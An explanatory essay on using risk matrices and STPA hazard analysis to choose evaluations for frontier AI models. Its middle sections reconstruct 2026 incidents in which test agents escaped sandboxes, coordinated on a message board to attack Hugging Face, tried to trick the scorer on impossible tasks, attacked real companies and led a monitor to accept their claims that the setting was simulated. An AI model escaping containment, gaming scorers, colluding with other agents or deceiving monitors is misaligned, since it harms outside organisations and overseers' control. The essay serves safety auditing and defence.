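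*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 that crashed on landing. The plane's software blocked the thrust reversers, which help a plane stop, until it detected that the plane was on the ground. This required at least 6.3 tons on each main leg of the landing gear and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. An unusual landing didn't meet these conditions at first. The software followed its rule exactly and kept the reversers off, and the pilots couldn't override it. The reversers came on nine seconds after touchdown, and the plane overran the runway and caught fire.

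*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a less dramatic case at Google in 2021. A program called the quota rightsizer reduces the computing resources reserved for a service that consistently uses less than its quota. The usage figure it received for a critical service was far too low, so it calculated a much smaller quota. It held the change for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received a message about it, and when the change took effect there was a major outage.

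The usage figure was false, so something did go wrong in one part. But the rightsizer and the delay both worked as designed. The delay didn't help because no engineer knew about it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that most accidents in complex systems come from interactions between parts that are all working as designed. They give no count, and a company that has already fixed most of its unreliable parts will see proportionally more accidents of this kind.

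In a matrix, each owner usually lists what could go wrong in one process. Checking combinations of processes in the same way would take much longer. Twelve processes form 66 pairs, 220 groups of three and 495 groups of four. If the invented developer's staff spent 20 minutes on each, the pairs would take 22 hours and the groups of three another 73. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, so the staff need a way to find the few that matter.

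### STPA on a release decision

Leveson and Thomas developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find harms that arise between processes. Analysts start with the outcomes they want to prevent, map who controls what, and look for decisions that would be dangerous in some circumstances. In the following hypothetical case, a release decision is based on an evaluation of an earlier version of the model.

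Version A of the invented developer's new model scores 41% on the hacking evaluation. The company requires a cyber classifier for any model that scores above 50%, so version A doesn't need one. But version A also writes too many false reports, so the post-training team retrains it. The new version, B, is more persistent and could solve 58% of the hacking tasks. Because the retraining was meant to fix false reports, the evaluators repeat only the 500 impossible tasks. Version B passes, and they add its file to the list of tested files. The chief risk officer gets a report with version B's honesty result and version A's hacking score, and she approves the release. The release software finds version B on the list and releases it to the public without the cyber classifier it should have had.

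The matrix already has a row for releasing a retrained version that nobody has tested. The control in that row worked because somebody had tested version B, but those tests didn't cover hacking.

In STPA, the analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that the company or other people find unacceptable, such as criminals using the model to break into companies. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the public can use a model whose safeguards are too weak for its capabilities. A system can stay in a hazardous state for weeks before anyone is hurt, as Google's did while its quota change was pending, so the company may have time to notice and correct it.

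The analysts then draw the control structure. A controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions. It acts on something through control actions and learns about the results through feedback. For the release, the structure might look like this:

| Controller | Control action | What it acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | Approves, restricts or delays a release | Release software | Evaluation report |
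| Head of evaluations | Orders tests | Evaluation team | Test scores |
| Head of post-training | Orders retraining | The model | Number of false reports |
| Release software | Accepts or refuses a file | Public service | List of tested files |

Each controller also has a process model, its understanding of whatever it controls. The chief risk officer believes that the scores in the report describe the file she is about to release. She gets no feedback from the head of post-training, so she has no way to find out if the report mixes two versions. Gaps like this seem to be common. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most software developers design control actions thoughtfully but spend little or no time on feedback.

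The next step is to list unsafe control actions. STPA has four types, shown here for the chief risk officer's approval:

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| She doesn't give it when she should | She withholds approval from an update that repairs a dangerous flaw in the public model |
| She gives it in circumstances that make it dangerous | She approves version B on the strength of version A's hacking score |
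| She gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She approves version B before the evaluators have finished testing it |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Her approval of version A remains valid after engineers retrain the model |

An approval is dangerous only in certain circumstances, so the analysts must state those circumstances each time. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) illustrates this with a butter knife, which may be safe or unsafe depending on the context.

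Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe four kinds, depending on whether the problem lies in the controller, the feedback, the path of the control action or the thing under control. For the release of version B, they could be:

- The chief risk officer sees that the hacking score belongs to version A, but assumes that retraining for honesty can't affect hacking.
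- The report lists all the scores under the model's name and leaves out the version numbers.
- She approves only version A, but the release software applies her approval to the newest file.
- The software releases version A, but some data centres loaded version B for a trial and continue to serve it.

These scenarios need different solutions. Printing a version number beside every score would fix the report but not help with the data centres. A rule that any new file cancels all earlier scores, until the head of evaluations decides which tests to repeat, would help with the chief risk officer's mistaken assumption.

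### Adapting the method for AI

Safety engineers developed STPA for industries such as aviation, where people mostly agree about what counts as an accident. Rismani and colleagues adapted it for AI while analysing the infection warning for babies, the automatic insulin dosing and the picture generator. They call their version PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The researchers had to broaden the idea of a loss. The six losses they list for the image generator include loss of creativity and loss of diversity, and none is an injury. They also limited each analysis to how the system is developed and used, because developers can choose data and designs but have little control over what a model learns.

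Another change was to let the parts of a system switch roles. The infection warning is supposed to advise doctors, but if the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the software in effect controls what they do, and the diagram has to show this. The same could happen at an AI company where a model reviews code and staff always accept its conclusions. Rismani and colleagues point out that even if an audit found the infection warning accurate enough, a doctor who trusts it too much could still misdiagnose a baby.

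The most useful addition for choosing evaluations is a category of loss scenario in which a system's capabilities outgrow its safeguards. Retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do, while the filters and procedures stay the same. According to Rismani and colleagues, traditional STPA doesn't typically consider this because it deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed. This happened with Version B, whose hacking ability rose after the company had decided that no classifier was needed.

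The three case studies don't show that STPA finds more than another method would, because Rismani and colleagues didn't compare it with one. None of the three systems was an AI agent. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards with experts and against published research, but another analyst might have found different ones. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. Comparing the lists would also allow a capture-recapture estimate of how many hazards they had all missed.

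### A developer reconstructed from public documents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that staff use inside an AI company. They had no access to a company's internal records, so they put together a description of a generic developer from published safety frameworks, risk reports, laws and research. They then analysed it with three methods.

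STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is meant for systems that exist only as a description. Analysts check whether the description names a controller, an action and feedback for each commitment it contains. Carlucci and colleagues used it with a 21-row model of the developer and found about 50 points where the documents were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents described technical protections in some detail but were much vaguer about who was responsible for the policies behind them. Four control actions, including incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessment, had no named owner. The documents also named someone who could expand a deployment, but nobody who could restrict it.

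Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have these owners without mentioning them in public documents. An ordinary matrix would also reveal some of the gaps, since the owner column would be blank. It would be less likely to show that nobody maintains the policy behind a control. For example, a row might name the engineer who runs the software that enforces access rules, while nobody is responsible for updating the rules.

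With STPA, they found that a correct decision to stop a model could come too late because of delays in the organisation. They used FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to study how safety can decline when nothing fails. FRAM analysts describe how much each activity normally varies, then ask what would happen if several were at the poor end of their acceptable range at the same time. In one resulting pattern, a company relaxes several safeguards a little, each for a sensible reason, until they no longer make up for one another's weaknesses. In another, a new model replaces the old one overnight while the safeguards are still calibrated for the old one.

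These findings are hypotheses for a developer to check. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs in practice, and they expect other analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They chose not to rank the findings because nobody outside a developer has the data to do so. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. FRAM also doesn't cover a model that deliberately tries to evade its safeguards.

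Carlucci and colleagues' pattern about replacing a model closely resembles the category Rismani and colleagues added. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because Carlucci and colleagues cite Rismani and colleagues' earlier paper and used one of the same methods.

### Could the matrix have rows for hand-overs?

A defender of the matrix can reply that it could include these risks. The invented developer could go through its 66 pairs of processes and add a risk issue for each pair in which one process passes something to the other. This would take 22 hours and would probably be worth the time.

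Such rows could catch failures like that of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and destroyed itself after one piece of software passed a number to another, which treated it as a 16-bit integer. Holthaus explains that the designers trusted the receiving software because it had worked in Ariane 4. A row for that hand-over might have prompted someone to test it with Ariane 5's numbers.

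Google's quota outage would have been harder to catch. A row could have covered the false usage figure, but people listing hand-overs would have had no reason to list a message about the pending change, because no such message existed. Analysts who draw a control structure ask what feedback each controller gets, so they are more likely to notice when feedback is missing.

A check of pairs could also miss the problem with version B. The post-training team told the evaluators about the retraining, the evaluators sent the chief risk officer a report, and the release software let through the file that post-training produced. Each pair seems fine on its own, but the harm depends on all three processes and on what the chief risk officer believed about the report.

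But once somebody has thought of this scenario, it fits easily into one row: "The evaluators repeat only some tests after retraining, so the chief risk officer relies on an old hacking score and releases a model without the classifier it needs." The interaction argument is therefore a much stronger objection to finding risk issues one process at a time than to keeping them in a table. The invented developer can use STPA to find such issues, then add each one to the matrix with an owner who has authority over all the processes involved. Here that would be the chief risk officer, since the heads of post-training and evaluations could each reasonably say that they had done their own part.

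Analysts using STPA can leave a controller out of the diagram, just as process owners can leave a risk issue off a list. STPA also can't show what a model can do. It could reveal that the chief risk officer had an old hacking score, but the evaluators would have to test version B to learn that the score had risen to 58%.

### What the analysis costs and what it finds

The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, which first used it in 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites Falzone and Thomas's 2021 account of a pilot on the reliability of Google's services. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

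Klein and colleagues describe a quicker analysis, of a system that adds road closures to Google Maps. The system compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent only the differences. If Google Maps failed to add a closure, the system would treat it as added and never send it again. Their slides describe this as a case where "No component failed." The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, and they estimate that repairs after launch would have taken months. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) reports that an analysis of a Google training programme took about 50 hours over four months. Its findings were accurate but not exhaustive.

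Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each analysis of Google's most complex systems takes weeks of an engineer's time, and that the analyses have together found hundreds of scenarios. The method has spread since the pilot. According to Klein, Barroso and Holthaus's *STPA for Software Workshop*, Barroso has spent five years applying it and a related method to dozens of critical systems.

All of these reports come from people who use or teach the method. The four incidents in the pilot also depend on a judgement made after the engineers knew what had gone wrong. Hundreds of scenarios could correspond to many prevented outages or only a few, because a scenario may never lead to an accident. Google can at least compare its results with a long record of outages, but an AI developer has no such record for catastrophes.

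Learning the method adds to the work. Google's three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and Holthaus reports that most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis* suggests that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks. Leveson claims that her approach is orders of magnitude cheaper than traditional ones, which is hard to reconcile with the student experiment in which STPA took longer than the alternatives.

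AI models might reduce the work of hazard analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) that people who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards before harm occurs. They propose using language models to support the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had a model suggest loss scenarios, but warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

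An analysis as large as the one on road closures would take the hypothetical developer only slightly longer than going through its 66 pairs. It would make sense to start with a few decisions that involve many processes, such as releasing a model, connecting a new one to internal systems, or withdrawing one from public use.

### Exercises for the whole system

Many loss scenarios lead directly to a design change, such as adding version numbers to scores. Others call for tests that the owner of a single process wouldn't think of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis* suggests using loss scenarios in tabletop exercises, where people talk through an imagined emergency. These exercises take few resources, but participants can only say what they think they would do, and auditors consider people's answers the weakest kind of evidence.

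Klein and colleagues use STPA to examine why engineers might fail to return a faulty service to its previous version. Two teams may share the duty to respond, each expecting the other to act. The engineer on duty may not have permission to make the change. Or the old version may fail to start because someone has switched off another service it needs. An AI company could have the same problems when it tries to withdraw a model. A tabletop exercise could miss them, because somebody would probably say "we restore the old version" and everyone would move on without learning that it no longer starts.

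The hypothetical developer therefore runs three live exercises, using test copies of its systems when a mistake could affect customers. The thresholds are also hypothetical.

| Exercise | Processes involved | Result that would change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain a harmless test model in the last week before a mock release | Post-training, capability evaluation, release decision | The chief risk officer approves it on an old score: no real release until every score shows its version |
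| The incident team has to withdraw the newest model and restore the previous one | Monitoring, incident response, serving and access | It takes more than an hour: the company delays the release |
| Testers repeat a set of attacks on the new model while the old safeguards are still in place | Post-training, building safeguards, internal deployment | More attacks succeed than with the old model: staff don't get the new one yet |

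The exercise with the old safeguards is a safeguard evaluation, which follows from the scenarios in which a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards. The other two are control tests that cover several processes at once. The company can't replace them with separate tests of each process, because the chief risk officer could still approve version B even if the retraining team, the evaluators and the release software all passed their own tests.

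STPA can also show that more capability evaluations are needed. If a safeguard is adequate only while the model lacks some ability, the analysis shows which ability the evaluators have to measure. For example, the invented developer may let its model run code on a server connected to other systems because it believes the model can't break out of its sandbox. The evaluators should then test that belief on every new version.

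Any risk issues that STPA adds to the matrix start without evidence. If the invented developer found six more, its plain coverage would fall from 29 of 58 (50%) to 29 of 64 (45%), even though it would know more about its risks. Its estimate of 100 risk issues might not include some of the six, because both of its teams had searched one process at a time.

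## What the 2026 testing incidents show about the method

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so we can ask which rows of a matrix would have described these failures and whether the tests in those rows would have found the faults beforehand.

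Applying the matrix to past incidents is a poor substitute for a real trial, but no developer is known to have chosen its evaluations with such a matrix and published the result. The rows below are also reconstructions, and risks are easier to identify after an incident. One way to limit hindsight bias is to credit the matrix with a row only if the company had information before the incident that could have led someone to write it.

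### What happened

OpenAI's technical report describes tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it didn't intend to release. It left off the safeguards that customers' models have, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

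The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the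 road ahead* (2026), many agents already had the right answer and kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to make a further check.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, all in test environments built by its contractor Irregular. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of that company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it recognised the target was real.

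In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. Anthropic's later assessment describes a fourth incident among them, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January.

### Faults that a careful matrix should catch

The open internet connection is the easiest fault to fit into a row of the breakdown. The process is the management of contractors, and the control is the contractor's configuration of the test environment. Before each run, someone checks the control by trying to reach an outside address from every machine the model can use. This check takes minutes and would have revealed the open connection.

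Nobody made that check, and the fault went unnoticed for months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached before its July report hadn't noticed anything. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter that the earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. The January incident went undetected for at least six months.

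In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A list of processes that included contractors would have made the omission easier to see, because their row would have been blank.

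OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Before the incident, the company used automated monitors to read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many models in training, but the monitors didn't run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. But an auditor could have found the gap before the incident by listing every kind of work that models do at the company and checking which kinds the monitors covered.

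The same control test applies to filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had warnings it didn't act on in time. In late May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response still didn't understand that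 the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

A matrix would list this risk under incident response: "Staff see agents getting out of a test but have no rule for when to stop it, so the test continues." A live exercise with a mock alert would probably have exposed the problem. An auditor might also have found it by asking what happened after the alert of 27 June. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

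The impossible tasks were visible in OpenAI's own records. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and ExploitGym's developers had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The control test is to confirm that each task has a working solution. Deleting every unsolved task would go too far, because evaluators need some tasks that no model has solved yet to measure the next model.

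### Where a control test would have passed

OpenAI had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the incident. The agents got out by using flaws that nobody knew about, so an auditor who compared the sandbox with its specification might have found nothing wrong. The repair in early July could also have looked successful, because three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Another attempt succeeded about 35 hours later.

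The row therefore needs a safeguard evaluation, in which a capable model tries to escape the sandbox under close supervision. This takes many attempts, because a small trial can easily miss a rare escape. If one run in 1,000 leads to an escape, a trial of 20 runs has about a 2% chance of revealing the problem, but 20,000 agents would escape about 20 times. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to run this kind of test before an evaluation, ideally at length, because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs.

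Isolation can't be the only control, because some tests need an internet connection. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model access on purpose, so checking for an open connection would not have revealed a problem. They needed to know how the model would use that access.

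In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Its later assessment withdrew much of that, finding that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as part of the exercise. Someone who followed the July account might have answered "no" to the first of the four questions, whether the risk depends on the model, and asked only for a control test. But a well-behaved model would not have attacked anyone through the connection, even though it was open.

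The row also needs a propensity evaluation. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, although its earlier reports had described milder forms of both tendencies. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

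At a rate of 82%, even five runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but someone had to think of the scenario first. The rates are hard to interpret because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also described some part of the situation as fake, which was correct in these tests.

Anthropic also replayed a moment from the Opus 4.7 incident with small changes. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of the unchanged replays. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, and a firmer note in the instructions reduced it to zero. Stating which systems are out of bounds is an easy control to add, and an auditor can check for it by reading the instructions.

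Monitors need testing against realistic cases too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was hidden from it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A control test would have missed the problem because it would have confirmed only that the monitor was switched on.

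OpenAI likewise built a propensity evaluation after its incident, to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get than under test conditions. A team that tested only the customer version could easily have concluded that the model was safe to run on ExploitGym.

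### Agents that found one another

A matrix would probably not have included the message board at first. A process owner might well have thought of the risk that an agent would break into another system to finish its task. The evaluators would then have tested a single agent in an empty sandbox, with no messages to read and no other agents to join.

The agents strongly influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Several agents refused to take part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and the group reached milestones that its members probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent paused because it recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent wrote "GO". Because the harm arose from interactions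 between agents, testing any one of them alone would have revealed little about it.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". If specialists in AI risk react like that, it seems unfair to expect a head of evaluations to have listed it in the spring. Under the credit rule, the answer is different for June. OpenAI's staff had seen message board activity in late May, about six weeks before the agents rebuilt the board and the attack began. If this process had an owner, that person could have added a row to the matrix in that time. The test would have been to run many agents at once on impossible tasks and count the messages between them. But the owner would have needed to hear about the observation, and the people in charge of OpenAI's response in July apparently hadn't.

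Even a test designed with full knowledge of the attack can be hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of the eight ordinary models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a model it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. Anthropic's ordinary models may be less inclined to behave this way, or the simulation may lack something that mattered in the real case, such as hundreds of live agents.

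A developer might be able to prevent an accident without foreseeing all of it. OpenAI attributes the accident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. If every task had been solvable, far fewer agents would have looked for help, and a working monitor would have alerted somebody. This is a good reason to include routine checks in a matrix, such as whether tasks can be solved and whether monitors work. But the agents found a new way out within two days of the July repair, so closing one gap might only have delayed them.

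### The reconstructed rows

| Company and process | Risk issue | Control the company relied on | Test the row calls for | Would it have shown the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: management of contractors | A contractor leaves a test connected to the internet, and the model attacks a real company | The contractor's configuration | Control test: try to reach an outside address before each run | Yes |
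| Anthropic: post-training | The model explains away signs that its target is real and continues the attack | Alignment audits before release | Propensity evaluation with mixed signals and no permitted solution | Probably, if somebody had thought of the scenario |
| OpenAI: capability evaluation | Agents get impossible tasks and look for answers outside the test | None that OpenAI describes | Control test: confirm that each task has a solution | Yes |
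| OpenAI: capability evaluation | Agents find an unknown flaw in the sandbox and reach the internet | A sandbox that staff had tested | Safeguard evaluation: a model tries to get out, over many runs | Perhaps |
| OpenAI: monitoring | Monitors don't cover evaluations, so nobody sees an attack begin | Monitors on other work | Control test: compare the monitors' coverage with a list of all model use | Yes |
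| OpenAI: incident response | Staff see a warning but don't stop the test | On-call staff | Live exercise with a mock alert | Probably |
| OpenAI: capability evaluation | Supposedly isolated agents find one another and attack an outside company together | Isolation of each agent | Propensity evaluation with many agents at once | Probably not before late May, because nobody would have listed it |

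Three of the seven rows have a clear "yes", and all three need only a control test. That proportion doesn't measure how often a matrix would work, because a developer that found an open connection in time has no incident to disclose, and one that never searched its records doesn't know whether it had one. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it had to assemble transcripts for someone else.

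Outsiders have also checked little of the evidence for the most favourable rows. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. The three researchers spent a total of six days at the company. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The information about the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI's own account, which the researchers did not set out to confirm.

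Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. If the cause is in training, the first row that needs changing may belong to the head of post-training, who doesn't appear in OpenAI's half of the table.

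### A release that testing stopped

Testing before release can also lead a company to hold a model back. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

In a matrix, the process would be the release decision, and the risk issue would be a model that exceeds its permissions while doing a customer's task and damages someone else's systems. Nobody wants that harm, so the row needs a propensity evaluation. The result changed a decision, as the third of the four questions requires. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to look for records of cases like this, in which safety findings stopped a deployment.

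The case is weaker evidence for the matrix itself. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company two months earlier, so it had an obvious reason to test whether a new model stays within its limits, even without a table of processes. Shelving the release also protects only against harm from public use. OpenAI had never planned to release the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a developer that withholds a model from the public still has to decide which tests it must pass before staff can run it.

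## Checking the coverage claim and revising it

A developer can sincerely believe that its tests are adequate and still be wrong. OpenAI's staff, for example, had tested their sandbox before the agents got out of it. Someone else, such as a board member, an outside auditor or a regulator, therefore has to judge the coverage claim. This reviewer usually can't repeat the evaluations but can check whether the matrix supports what the developer says about them.

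Suppose the hypothetical developer postpones its release by a month and then states that its evaluations cover its risks. By its count, it has adequate evidence for 50 of its 58 risk issues (86%), including all ten severe ones. These figures and all the reviewer's findings are invented. The reviewer makes three checks using the developer's records, a fourth to find what those records leave out, and a fifth just before release, because engineers can change the model until then.

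### Tracing in both directions

The reviewer first asks for the evidence behind the risk issues. In the row on hidden failures, the matrix lists eight false reports in 500 impossible tasks, which is within the limit of ten. She asks for the tasks and learns that engineers have since solved 140 of them, so only 360 were impossible. All eight false reports came from those 360. That rate is equivalent to about 11 in 500, which is over the limit, so the model should have gone back to post-training.

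She checks all ten severe rows and a random sample of the other 40. She has to draw the sample herself, because the company would be tempted to offer its best rows. If four of the 40 rows have bad evidence, a sample of 12 would miss all four about 22% of the time, and a sample of 20 would miss them about 5% of the time. If three of the 20 are bad, there are probably about six bad rows among the 40, and the company's real coverage is nearer 44 of 58, or 76%.

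A test result is of little use if nobody knows how it should affect the deployment decision. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frontier safety frameworks of five large developers with international risk management standards. They found that the frameworks often leave unclear how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. For each row in her sample, the reviewer therefore looks for a note, dated before the test, of which result would have changed the decision.

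Next she works in the other direction, from the evaluations to the risk issues. Financial auditors similarly follow entries in the accounts back to invoices to see whether the recorded sales happened, and follow delivery notes forward to the accounts to find anything the company left out.

The list of evaluations should come from the records of what ran on the company's computers. If the reviewer took it from the matrix, she would miss any test that somebody ran and didn't report. At the invented developer, the matrix cites 13 evaluations and the records show 16. One of the extra three is an old version of a test that the matrix already includes. Another is a persuasion test that the evaluators run out of habit. No row mentions manipulation, so the matrix probably needs a new one. The third is a second hacking evaluation with a better harness, on which the model scored 54%. The company requires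 a cyber classifier for scores above 50%, and the matrix gives only the first score, 46%.

The explanation may be innocent, such as a fault in the second harness. But the head of evaluations should have to give it in writing, and the row doesn't count as covered until she does.

### Owners who can act

The reviewer checks the owner column for blank cells, which are easy to find, and for named owners who aren't doing the job. Of the 58 rows, 53 name a current employee, three name a committee and two name people who have left. A row assigned to a committee has no owner in practice if each member assumes that somebody else is watching the test results.

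She then asks the owners of the severe rows what the last result was and what they would do if the next one were bad. The head of research engineering knows her results, but she can't suspend the model's access to the code without the head of product's agreement. She needs that authority, or someone else should own the row.

An owner also needs people and time. Ziosi and colleagues note that the standards stress the need for adequate resources, while most of the frameworks are vague about them or don't address them explicitly. The standards also separate the managers who are accountable for handling risks from the bodies that oversee them. If the chief risk officer owns a row and is also its only reviewer, nobody oversees how she handles that risk.

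### A fresh list from a second team

The first three checks can't reveal a risk issue that nobody listed or tested. To find such issues, the reviewer gives five people who haven't seen the matrix two days to list severe risk issues only. She gives them a description of the model, its users and the systems it can reach. They shouldn't start from the company's table of 12 processes, because they would then miss whatever it misses.

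The team lists 14 severe issues, eight of which are already in the matrix. By the capture-recapture reasoning used earlier, the matrix probably contains only a little over half of the severe issues. The company's claim to have evidence for all its severe risks is true only of the risks it had identified. Adding the six new issues lowers the claimed coverage to 50 of 64, or 78%.

The six issues matter more than the percentage, because a reviewer who reports only a percentage gives the company nothing to fix. If one of the six is serious enough to delay the release, it hardly matters whether the true total is 18 or 25.

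### Whether the released model is the one they tested

For the last check, an engineer runs the tested file and the released file through a program that reduces each to a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one of the billions of numbers in the model changes the hash. The reviewer doesn't have to see the weights, but she should watch the engineer compute both hashes. She should also choose which servers the released copies come from, because one data centre may still be running an older version.

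The same model file can behave very differently when the software around it changes, as GPT-6 Astra did with its two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. So the reviewer also compares the instructions, tools and filters in the test with those that customers will get. If customers will have a tool that the evaluators didn't give the model, the evidence may be out of date even though the hashes match.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

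An auditor gives reasonable assurance when she has enough evidence to state with high confidence, though not certainty, that the controls work. If she has done less work or seen less, she gives limited assurance, which states only that she found nothing to suggest that the controls don't work. She can honestly say this after examining only a small part of the evidence.

The level depends heavily on what the company lets her see. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types and explain that an auditor can offer only limited assurance if her access falls below a minimum. The table uses their four types.

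| Type of information | Examples | What the reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | Who is responsible for each risk, and whether the board dealt with objections |
| Procedural | Written procedures, evaluation methods, system documentation | Whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether people follow the procedures |
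| Technical | Logs, full test results, model weights | Whether the model and its safeguards behave as the company claims |

Structural information is the least sensitive, and Gomez and colleagues see the clearest case for unrestricted access to it. But it mainly shows what the company intends to do. In their example of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing had documented procedures, and only audits of daily work revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them.

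Technical information is the most sensitive, because someone who stole the weights could do enormous damage, but developers have found ways to share some of it. OpenAI let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini for a fixed period and at a limited rate. A company can also set up a "clean room", where the reviewer can read files but not copy them, on a machine with no outside connection.

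Sometimes the reviewer has to rely mostly on the company's answers. When METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic provided written responses, interviews and answers to a structured checklist. METR then rated the evidence as strong in some areas and limited in others. Such ratings are much more useful than a single verdict because readers can see which conclusions depend on the company's word.

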